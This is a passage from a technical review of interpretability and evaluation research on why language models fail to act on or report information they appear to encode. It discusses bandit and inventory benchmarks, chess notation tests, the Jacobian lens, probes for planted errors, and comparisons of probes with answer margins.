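In one sample response, after 11 presses, all on blue or green, the model gives blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and the other buttons infinity. It then writes that green has the highest score, and presses green. The model's action matches its written conclusion, and the mistake came earlier, when it compared the scores. Schmied and colleagues, however, present this as knowing without doing, and they don't report how many of the other errors came from the same kind of mistake.

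The agents' main difficulty seems to be trying new buttons. When the researchers made Gemma2 27B press every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the UCB rule.

The researchers also trained smaller versions of Gemma2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the game's rewards. After training, the 2-billion-parameter model lost less reward, and the share of the ten buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points. An extra training reward for pressing untried buttons raised that share from about 50 to 70 per cent. Schmied and colleagues say that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured the gap directly only in the 27-billion-parameter model without this training, because the smaller models struggled with the calculation. Their results show that training improves play, but not that it makes a model follow its own correct calculations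 more often.

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the test with three buttons and two models of about 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct calculated correctly in 13.7 per cent of steps and pressed the right button in 41.6 per cent of those. PaperGuide-7B, an agent for reading research papers, calculated correctly in 16.5 per cent and pressed the right button in 50.3 per cent of those. The paper describes this as a smaller knowing-doing gap. But both models calculated correctly and then pressed the wrong button in about 8 per cent of all steps, so by that measure PaperGuide-7B has no advantage.

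### Managing stock through hidden disruptions

The maze and button prompts contain everything the model needs to choose well. In many real tasks, an agent must first work out what is happening from incomplete evidence. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests this with an agent that manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. The agent's costs depend on six conditions that it can't observe directly, such as port congestion, a supplier's health and the level of demand. Each week, it sees indirect signs of these, such as how long ships wait for a berth. When it places an order, it must write down its reasons. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

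Comparing the agent with a player that could see the hidden conditions would mix up missing information with bad decisions. Deb and Krishnan therefore built a reference player that sees only what the agent sees. It keeps a probability for each possible state of the six conditions and updates it every week by Bayes' rule. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and takes whichever action from a short list costs least on average. The scale also has a lower reference point, a simple rule that tops up stock to a fixed level and ignores all signs of disruption:

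skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference player)

In one game, costs were $9,101 under the simple rule, $6,932 for the reference player and $8,539 for the agent, Claude Sonnet 5. Compared with the simple rule, the agent saved $562 and the reference player saved $2,169, so the agent's skill was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. The table gives results for four models that each played 50 games.

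| Model | Disruptions named | Average delay | Skill | Stock ran out in diagnosed weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models named most disruptions, usually in the week they began. But Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a rule that ignores disruptions.

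The last column is the study's "knowing-doing rate", the share of weeks in which the agent correctly named a disruption but still ran out of stock. A high rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed to respond. GPT-5.4 ran out in 26 per cent of the disrupted weeks it diagnosed but only 14 per cent of those it missed, and the pattern was the same for the other models. Severe disruptions are probably easier to notice and harder to prepare for. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

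The rate also doesn't capture overreaction. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek fixed its freight rates for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 units on top of 117 already in transit, although it was selling only about 20 a week. In another game, Claude ordered too little. It correctly identified port congestion but stopped ordering by sea because it had 104 units on the way, many of them held up by the congestion. Its shelves were empty for the last four weeks of the game.

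Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at choosing actions, not at working out the state. This is plausible, but naming a disruption is a weak test of understanding it. An agent gets credit for writing that the port is congested even if it misjudges how long the congestion will last. Claude's error about the stock in transit could come from a false belief about when the goods would become available. The detection figures also don't penalise false alarms, so DeepSeek and Grok may have spent some of their money on disruptions that weren't happening. The reference player is also given the exact probabilities of disruptions, while the models get only a description in words.

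The three approaches would give different information about the same mistake. Suppose an agent writes that the port is congested and then orders too little. The button-game method could show whether the agent had calculated the right order, if a fixed rule determined that order. STOCKTAKE would show how much the agent's decisions cost compared with those of a player with the same evidence. The maze method could find information in the agent's activations that it never wrote down, but researchers would have to infer the agent's goal.

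## Comparing what the model says with what it represents

The maze agent that walked into a wall named the wall correctly when researchers asked about it, but only in a separate run. Standard chess notation, by contrast, puts an action and a report in the same string. In "Qh4#", the first three characters give the move, and the hash sign marks it as checkmate. A model that writes moves this way can get one part right and the other wrong, and a program can check each part separately.

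### The hash sign as a test

The same queen move needs a different ending in each of these positions.

| Moves so far | Correct notation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.f3 e5 2.g4 | Qh4# | White has no legal reply |
| 1.f3 e5 2.h3 | Qh4+ | It is check, but a pawn can block on g3 |
| 1.Nf3 e5 2.g4 | Qh4 | The pawn on f2 shields the king, so it isn't even check |

To run the test, a researcher gives the model the record of a game followed by "Qh4" and compares its scores for the hash sign, the plus sign and a space. The hash score minus the plus score is an answer margin, and its AUC over many positions measures how well the model separates mates from ordinary checks. The researcher supplies the move, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model would have played it. A second run, in which the model chooses its own moves, shows how often it plays an available mate. A model that plays mates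 but marks them with a plus sign acts on the fact that the move is mate without reporting it.

The hash sign comes after the move, so a correct hash shows that the model recognises a mate it has just written, not that it foresaw one. Some models treat the hash and the square before it as a single token, so the researcher has to compare the probabilities of whole strings. A missing hash is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because some game records leave the sign out. Other notations have no mate sign to test. Toshniwal and colleagues used one that writes each move as its starting and ending squares, and *LLM Chess* (2025), a benchmark of general language models, does the same.

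*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a 2023 online post, describes three relevant games. In one, ChatGPT gave checkmate with 19...Qe8# and included the hash sign, which denotes checkmate. In another, the author says that ChatGPT believed its 13th move, a queen check, was mate and had overlooked that White's queen could capture. But the post prints that move with a plus sign, which denotes only check. In the third, GPT-4 checkmated the author in 24 moves and did not recognise this even when the author asked it which move to play in reply. GPT-4 thus played a mating move without reporting the mate, although a single game can't show whether it had encoded the mate or played it by luck.

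### Playing legal moves and writing out the board

The post's main finding was that GPT-3.5's chess ability depended on the prompt. When the author supplied the full game record before every move and asked only for the next move, the model played at about 1000 Elo and made legal moves for the first 20 to 30 turns. In ordinary conversation, it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 in one game and move 14 in another. The author guessed that a full record looks more like the games in the training data. According to a later note, a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played consistently legal moves at 1800 to 2000 Elo.

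Writing out the board was harder for GPT-3.5. The author asked it to track the position in FEN, a standard line of text listing the pieces row by row. It made errors from the start, and its first illegal move came on move 7. Readers who asked ChatGPT to draw the board also found errors in the drawings.

There are simpler explanations for this result than a model that uses a board it can't report. The author thinks the model had seen too little FEN in training. A wrong board in the conversation can also mislead the model in later moves. One reader pointed to ChessGPT, a different model from Karvonen's Chess-GPT, which learned from both notations and could convert lists of moves into FEN with high accuracy. Writing out the board therefore seems to be a separate skill that needs its own training.

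General models have improved since then, though unevenly. *LLM Chess* tested more than 50 of them and found that only the strongest reasoning models consistently beat a player that moves at random, even when they could ask for a list of legal moves. The Spectator's *LLM chess* describes games between general models in which play was still poor, but most ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for an illegal move.

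The most recent figures on legal moves come second-hand from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of a public leaderboard. The AI model Claude wrote the summary in July 2026. Each score on the leaderboard is the share of a model's moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games that contain no illegal move. The scores were 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.890 for GPT-5.5, 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.764 for Claude Fable 5. Neither share can exceed 1, so GPT-5.4 made an illegal move in at most 8.5 per cent of its games, and Claude Fable 5 in at most 23.6 per cent.

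According to the summary, these models don't represent the board adequately. Its main evidence is that the share of Claude Opus's moves that were legal rose from 8 to 73 per cent when the prompt listed the legal moves. But a model can pick a move from a list without representing the board. The list would also help whether a model had lost track of the pieces or applied the rules badly, so the improvement isn't evidence for one over the other. Even with the list, 27 per cent of the moves were illegal, which suggests some difficulty other than tracking the board.

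A more direct test would be to have the model write out the board and choose a move in the same position. If the written board is correct but the move is illegal, the model has probably misapplied the rules. If the written board is wrong but the move is legal on the real one, the model may have erred only in writing out the board. If the move is illegal on the real board but legal on the written one, the same mistake probably explains both errors.

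### Good moves with faulty explanations

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, with both models set to reason at length. *ChessBench* rates the same Gemini model at 1149. The figures don't contradict each other, because the rating scales differ, but they show how little one can learn about a model's ability from a single rating.

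The researchers also asked each model to state the line of play it expected. They counted a move as a mistake if it reduced the player's expected score by at least 10 percentage points compared with the best move. In 1,000 positions from ordinary games, Gemini's first move avoided a mistake in 89.0 per cent, but its whole line was free of mistakes in only 63.0 per cent. In about a quarter of positions, it chose a reasonable move but supported it with a faulty line. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar gap, with 86.8 per cent for the first move and 61.5 per cent for the whole line. Some drop is inevitable because a longer line has more places to go wrong.

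Their own system, QUEEN, is meant to turn the internal representations of a chess network into words. It connects a Leela network, which is not a language model, to a small language model called SmolLM3. At first the researchers kept both networks fixed and trained only the connecting layers and some new tokens for squares and pieces. The training questions began with simple facts, such as which pieces stand on the g-file, and went on to positions several moves ahead.

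After this training and a further round on example explanations, the system's first move avoided a mistake in 73.9 per cent of tactical puzzles. A version that skipped the questions did so in only 1.3 per cent, although it had access to the same Leela activations. A language model can therefore make little use of information another network has computed until it has learned to read that information.

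After seven more rounds of training, QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, far above the general models. Its explanations did not improve as much. QUEEN scored 2.76 out of 5 for the correct use of chess ideas such as forks and pins, compared with 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.30 for Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so its high score is suspect, but that doesn't explain why Gemini scored higher than QUEEN. The researchers think QUEEN invents tactical ideas and that these errors persist from one round of training to the next.

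### Asking a model to explain what it has learned

In 2026, another group of researchers tested whether models can explain skills they have just learned. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b to answer four kinds of problem immediately, without written reasoning:

- **Chess puzzles:** given a position, the model writes the first move of the solution.
- **Hot Square Capture:** this is an invented game on a 4 × 4 board. Each player has one piece, which moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. Capturing the other piece wins, but a piece can capture only from a "hot" square, one where the row and column numbers add up to an even number.
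- **Table lookup:** the model looks up two symbols in a table of numbers, subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and finds the result in a table of colours. The instructions never mention subtraction, and both tables change every time.
- **Sorting:** the model puts four to eight numbers in increasing order.

The researchers then asked the models to state the rules and explain their answers. Accuracy rose on all four tasks during training, but the explanations of chess and Hot Square Capture did not improve. The models invented rules, for example that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. When Llama explained its chess moves, it often called pieces by the names of their squares, such as "the a1".

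Both models could usually explain sorting, though they sometimes described it as alphabetical order. This success is hard to interpret because the model had the sorted list available when it gave its explanation, and increasing order is an obvious guess. The researchers had seen the same problem in a version of the lookup task that used addition, where the trained model often stated the rule correctly but had guessed it about as often before training.

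The researchers trained both models on Hot Square Capture again, this time by reinforcement learning, and let them reason in words before each move. Both learned to play, but neither learned to state the correct rules or give correct reasons for its moves. When asked for the rules, Llama gave wrong ones, and gpt-oss-20b repeatedly answered that it didn't know them.

One limitation the researchers name is that the models learned the tasks so narrowly that small changes, such as having to insert one new number into a sorted list, often caused trouble. Another is that chess needed much longer training, which damaged the models' ability to explain anything about chess. That ability disappeared completely when the training didn't include ordinary instruction-following examples. So a bad explanation of a chess move may show only that training damaged the model's ability to explain.

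The experiment also compares what the models say only with what they do, so it has no independent evidence of how they solved the tasks. Hot Square Capture has only 480 positions, so a model might have memorised good moves without encoding the rule about hot squares, and would then have no rule to report. Probing for hot squares and then editing the representations found could settle whether the models encode the rule.

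Readers disagreed about how far the results generalise. One suspected that reasoning models would do better, and was more surprised by the results after learning that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. Others still expected larger models to do better, and pointed to earlier experiments in which models correctly described tendencies they had acquired in training, such as a preference for risky choices. One reader suggested that the results differ because a preference for risk fits a familiar type of person, so a model can infer it from the character it plays. A model can't infer the rules of an invented game this way, the reader argued, because no familiar type of person knows them.

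The researchers propose rewarding a model for explanations that help an untrained copy do the same task. The model could earn this reward just by writing the answer into the explanation. Requiring it to write one set of rules for the whole task before it sees any question could prevent this.

### The Jacobian lens

A model might fail to report a fact because it encodes the fact in a form that its reports don't draw on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to look for the information that reports do draw on. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

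Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, develops the logit lens, which works only if the middle layer represents words along roughly the same directions as the last layer. The Jacobian lens estimates how to translate between the two:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

Here *h*(*t*) is the list of activations at the chosen layer for token *t*, and *h*_final(*t*′) is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one, *t*′. The fraction is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. It records how much each number in the last layer changes when a number in the middle layer changes slightly. The researchers average these tables over all pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts, then use the result to read any activations from that layer:

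lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

The norm step rescales the numbers, and *W* is the output layer's table of weights. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are those the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

The average covers many texts because a single text would mix an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word with that word's particular role in the text. Gurnee and colleagues found that lenses trained to match the model's final output tend to show the answer early and miss the steps before it.

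For example, neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, 8, mentions a spider, but the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this word, the researchers swapped it for "ant". Each word has its own direction in the activations, so they measured the strength along both directions and exchanged the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6. Over 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the answer matching the new word 70 per cent of the time.

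### A small set of reportable concepts

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts the lens finds form a small set that the model can report and use flexibly in reasoning. They compare this set to the "global workspace" proposed in neuroscience, a shared store of information that many brain processes can access. According to the theory, people become conscious of information when it enters this store. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

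To test the claim about reports, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They recorded the pattern of activations for each concept and split it into a combination of 16 lens directions, which accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. Swapping the lens part for that of another concept moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an equally large swap of the remainder.

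Probes can use any part of the activations, so a probe might accurately decode a concept from the large remainder even though that part has almost no direct effect on the model's reports.

The lens can also pick up something that the model never says. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it usually rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model argued for the option it had been given in 88 per cent of cases. When the opening was a factual error or otherwise clearly wrong, the model argued for it only 3 per cent of the time. The researchers interpret "BUT" as an objection that the model doesn't voice. That is plausible, but a single word doesn't show what the objection is.

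### Swapping Spanish for French

The most important experiment for comparing reports with actions used short passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the lens showed the word "Spanish". The researchers replaced it with "French" in the activations for the accompanying question, then gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
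| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to questions like the first four changed in almost every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. So the model had the same reportable fact available each time but used it only for some tasks.

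One weakness is that the researchers edited the activations for the question but not those for the passage, so the model could continue in Spanish by relying on the Spanish words in the passage. The result still means that writing Spanish doesn't depend on the representation that the swap changed, but it doesn't show what it does depend on.

In a second experiment, the model read 11 passages with lines of a fixed width. When it continued a passage, it started new lines in the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly, for example "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties in the activations for every token changed that answer to "65", but didn't change where the model started new lines. The swap had little to act on during normal writing, since the lens showed no numbers there.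 The model must therefore keep track of line length in a form the lens doesn't detect.

Together, these experiments suggest that a model's reports and routine actions can depend on different encodings of the same fact. A chess model might use one encoding of the mate to choose Qh4 and another to answer questions about it. An edit could then change its answer to "Is Qh4 mate?" without changing its move, or change its move without changing its answer. Researchers who claim that a model uses a fact therefore need to specify what it uses the fact for. The model might answer a question about a position correctly without having used that information to choose its move, or answer incorrectly despite having had the information when it moved.

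### Words without statements

The lens is seriously limited as a tool for studying facts, because it finds single tokens and a fact is a relation between several things. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them. In chess, the lens might show "queen", "mate" and "king" whether the model represents that Qh4 is mate, that Qh4 is not mate, or that White is threatening mate. The board probes don't have this problem, because each is trained to read one complete statement, such as "a black queen is on h4".

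*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects invited responses that Anthropic published alongside the paper. In it, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite an earlier Anthropic finding that a model's explanation of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them. They compare this to how people often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

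Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible AI consciousness, focus on what the lens might miss. A model could have a single representation for "sheepdog", even though the word may take several tokens to write. It could also represent a dog differently depending on whether the dog does something or has something done to it. They agree that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, but doubt that the evidence yet shows a single unified system. Because the lens selects directions that have large effects on the output, these directions might have little else in common and be influential for different reasons.

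Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who found the linear encoding of the board in OthelloGPT, was more convinced. He accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, and regards the lens as an easy but noisy way to read it. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, so he recommends it more for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them. He also expects these errors to matter more when researchers use the lens to edit activations than when they only read them.

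Nanda and two junior researchers repeated part of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public, using only 25 short texts to build the lens. He says they replicated the core claims, but the results varied:

| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model what to think about | Moderate success |
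| Questions across languages | Replicated, for both reading and editing |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Planning rhymes, and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The result for two-step questions removes the evidence for a separate middle step in this model. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, swapping "France" may change the answer because it also changes "Paris" a little. Nanda suggests that the questions were too easy, and that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the replication or from a weaker model. The tests he lists don't include the swap of Spanish for French, so the evidence that reports and routine writing can differ in this way still comes from a small number of passages and from Anthropic's own models.

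### Planted errors and stated confidence

A model can also report how sure it is. Goel and colleagues tested whether these reports reflect errors that probes can detect. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps, then made versions in which an earlier step had the wrong result. These errors included results that were too high by one, ten times too large, or in the wrong unit. Later steps carried the error forward. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one both with and without written reasoning.

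The probes detected the planted errors with an AUC above 0.98. When the researchers left one kind of error out of the training data, the probes still detected it with an AUC above 0.91. But when the researchers asked the models for a confidence score, the answers fell almost entirely at the two ends of the scale. The researchers report that answers at both ends were wrong about equally often, but they don't give the figures. When the models didn't write out their reasoning, they expressed no doubt in any of the 258 outputs checked for each model.

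The probes detect an error in an earlier step, however, while the confidence score seems to concern the model's own answer, so the two don't measure quite the same thing. The models got 23 to 31 per cent of final answers right without a planted error, and the errors lowered this by 4 to 8 percentage points. The probes also couldn't predict which final answers a planted error would spoil (AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53). Asking the model directly whether the earlier step is correct would give a fairer comparison.

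It is also unclear how much information about the errors the models had computed. For one model, a probe reached an AUC of about 0.91 using only the average of the activations that enter the first layer. The network has done no computation at that point, so the probe must be detecting differences in the text, such as unusual numbers or units. The AUC rises above 0.98 in later layers, and this increase is a better measure of what the model has computed than the final score.

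The researchers tested one model, Qwen3-4B, both with and without written reasoning, and the reasoning didn't help. The probe's AUC stayed almost the same, but the model's accuracy fell from 27.9 to 1.2 per cent on problems with planted errors and from 29.1 to 12.8 per cent on problems without them. The outputs averaged only about 90 tokens, which is very short for written reasoning, so the model may often have run out of space before it reached an answer.

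The researchers also had models redo the step before the one where a probe flagged an error. This removed many of the planted errors, and the probes then flagged errors in 32 to 39 per cent of cases instead of 96 to 100 per cent. But the final answers were no more accurate overall, because redoing the step made nearly as many correct answers wrong as it corrected. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the errors can be decoded from the activations, not that the models use this information when they answer.

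## Finding where the fact is lost on the way to the answer

A probe reads a model's activations, while an ordinary test looks only at the written answer. The output scores lie between the two. If the scores favour the right answer, the model loses it only when choosing an answer from them, and anyone who can see the scores can correct this. If the scores don't favour the right answer but a probe can still find it, correcting the model requires access to its activations.

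### Correct answers that models rarely give

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect wrong answers from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes worked best on the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, they detected wrong answers to general-knowledge questions with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on output scores.

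The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. For some groups of questions this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, mainly where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. They concluded that a model can encode the right answer and still keep giving a wrong one. But they compared the probe's choice only with the model's default answer, its most frequent answer and a random one, not with the answer that had the highest output score. Elsewhere in the study, a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than the model's output scores.

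Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, built the missing comparison into a definition. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate

*K* = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher / all pairs

An *external* score ranks the answers using only the model's token probabilities, while an *internal* score can also use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if some internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external score.

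The researchers' internal score came from a linear probe. They tested three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and *P(True)*. To get P(True), they showed the model a question with a proposed answer and measured how strongly it favoured "correct" over "incorrect". The table gives scores from Gemma 2 9B for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

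| Proposed answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The correct answer has the higher writing probability in three pairs, the higher P(True) in five and the higher probe score in all eight. But the probe scores both correct answers below 0.5, so a 0.5 threshold for accepting individual answers would reject both.

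The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if the model hadn't produced it. On average, the probe's *K* was 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 14 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for Gemma.

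In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure is 7.2 per cent if we count only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent. The model may still be able to produce these answers, since an answer with a probability of one in a thousand would be missing from 1,000 samples 37 per cent of the time.

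### A model that always answers YES

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* argues that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already visible in the output scores. Its main test uses 600 sets of logical premises, each with one valid conclusion and one made invalid by a small edit, usually a negation. The model must answer YES or NO to whether each conclusion follows. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES for all 1,200 conclusions, so its accuracy was 50 per cent.

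A linear probe on a middle layer separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for forms of argument left out of its training. But the answer margin, which required no training, had an AUC of 0.887.

The margin is itself a weighted sum of activations:

*m* = (*w*_YES − *w*_NO) · *h*

Here *h* is the list of activations after the last layer, and *w*_YES and *w*_NO are the output layer's weights for the two words. The output layer therefore works much like a probe whose weights come from the model's own training. If the model can answer only YES or NO, it answers YES whenever *m* is above 0. The answer can be wrong because the weights pick out the wrong property, or because 0 is the wrong threshold.

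As with the four chess positions scored earlier, a wrong threshold alone can make the answers useless. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 7 and 6, and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3. The ranking is perfect, but the model answers YES every time because all four margins are above 0. A threshold of 5 would make every answer correct. The margins average 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the average is 3.2 standard deviations above 0.

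In Qwen3-0.6B, every margin was positive and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above 0. The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 forms of argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each form. Accuracy rose to 81.0 per cent. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labels, but it worked only because half the conclusions were valid.

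Putting four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. The average margin moved almost exactly to 0 and accuracy rose to 81.9 per cent, while the ranking of the conclusions stayed much the same. The researchers also varied the wording of the question, the answer words and their order in five models. Across 90 combinations, accuracy was generally lower the further the average margin was from 0 (a rank correlation of −0.93). A model's poor score under one wording is therefore weak evidence that it can't tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

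Some of the 81 per cent accuracy, however, may come from spotting odd sentences rather than from judging the logic. When the model received only the conclusion, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, probably because many of the edited sentences were implausible in themselves. The premises mattered much more when the edit swapped the roles of two things in a sentence without changing its words. For those conclusions, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the activations do carry information about the logic.

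### Three possible diagnoses

The same measurements can be used to find where the fact is lost in any model whose answers are no better than guessing. The first step is to restrict the model to the permitted answers, since the problem may only be the format. In free text, for example, the larger Qwen3-8B was right 84.8 per cent of the time, partly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers allowed only those two words, it was right 94.3 per cent of the time.

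The next step is to calculate the AUC on the same cases for both the margin and a probe that was not trained on them.

| Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Diagnosis | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The threshold is wrong | Fit a new threshold on other cases |
| Near 0.5 | High | The output layer misses the fact | Use the activations |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | There is no sign of the fact | None that only changes how the answer is read out |

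A model can have the first two problems at once. In Qwen3-0.6B, the wrong threshold was the larger problem, but the probe's AUC was also 0.076 higher than the margin's. That difference shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion one. Still, the probe was right on 63.4 per cent of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion version misjudged.

The margin can also be reliably wrong. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't, its margin AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The model had separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones well but attached the wrong letters to them. Suppose the valid conclusions in the example with four margins had scored 3 and 4 and the invalid ones 6 and 7. No threshold would get more than half of them right, but a threshold of 5 with the two answers reversed would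 get them all right.

Probing every layer can narrow down the second diagnosis. If the fact is easy to read in the middle of the network but not at the end, the late layers may have discarded or overridden it, as Leela's late layers do with some winning moves.

Many studies compare a probe only with the written answer, so they can't distinguish a wrong threshold from an output layer that misses the fact. The medical triage result described earlier has this limitation, as does *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026). *Structured but Silent* tested whether models can tell if a user's request requires outside information, a calculation, or a change to the world such as a booking. Probes on four models got all three judgements right for 92.5 to 94.8 per cent of 920 requests. The models' written classifications were much less accurate, even with four examples in the prompt. The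 models might not use the information when they answer, or they might favour certain labels.

### A task with almost nothing to find

The procedure would be useless if it found a hidden fact in every failure, so *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes a task that is hard for Qwen3-0.6B without writing out the steps. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model must judge whether a proposed final position is correct. The researchers made the false positions by shuffling the true ones among paths with the same number of steps, so that the position alone did not indicate whether it was correct. A probe on a model given only the position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

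Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so the procedure gave the third diagnosis. On paths of two or three steps, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704, which suggests that the model had computed part of the answer but its output layer did not use all of it.

Some information about the fact may still be present for the longer paths, since an AUC of 0.581 over 1,600 trials is probably above chance and a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form. But the difference between long and short paths is what we would expect if the procedure tracks how much the model has computed.

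### When the wording gives the answer away

A probe has little text to rely on when the answer is one word. In a further test, the same researchers had models write the conclusions themselves. Two other AI models judged whether each conclusion was correct, and the researchers tried to predict these verdicts from ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, these features reached an AUC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for probes on the activations. The small models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so many errors could be identified from length and format. A probe could also succeed by detecting that the answer is incomplete. Even before the model began to write, four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted success on new forms of argument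 better than any probe.

The labels were also a problem. The researchers first marked answers by matching keywords, which counted 15.7 per cent as correct, but the AI judges accepted only 5.5 per cent. Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's wording, so a probe can predict them without detecting whether the answer is right.

This raises a doubt about the results of Orgad and colleagues, who also applied probes to freely written answers. They mainly compared their probes with output scores and the models' own judgements of their answers, not with a baseline that uses features of the text. The logic result comes from a different task and different models, so it doesn't show that their probes detected only surface features, but it is a reason to add a text-feature baseline to their experiment.

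### Whether a wrong threshold explains the Volvo answers

A wrong threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their measure compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change their ranking.

Their external scores also already include an answer margin. To calculate P(True), the researchers have the model choose between "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, and ignore all other tokens. If *m* is the score for A minus the score for B, then

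P(True) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*))

P(True) rises with the margin *m*, so both rank the answers identically. The probe did better than P(True) in all three models on all four kinds of question. This is evidence for the second diagnosis, that the activations contain information that the output layer doesn't use.

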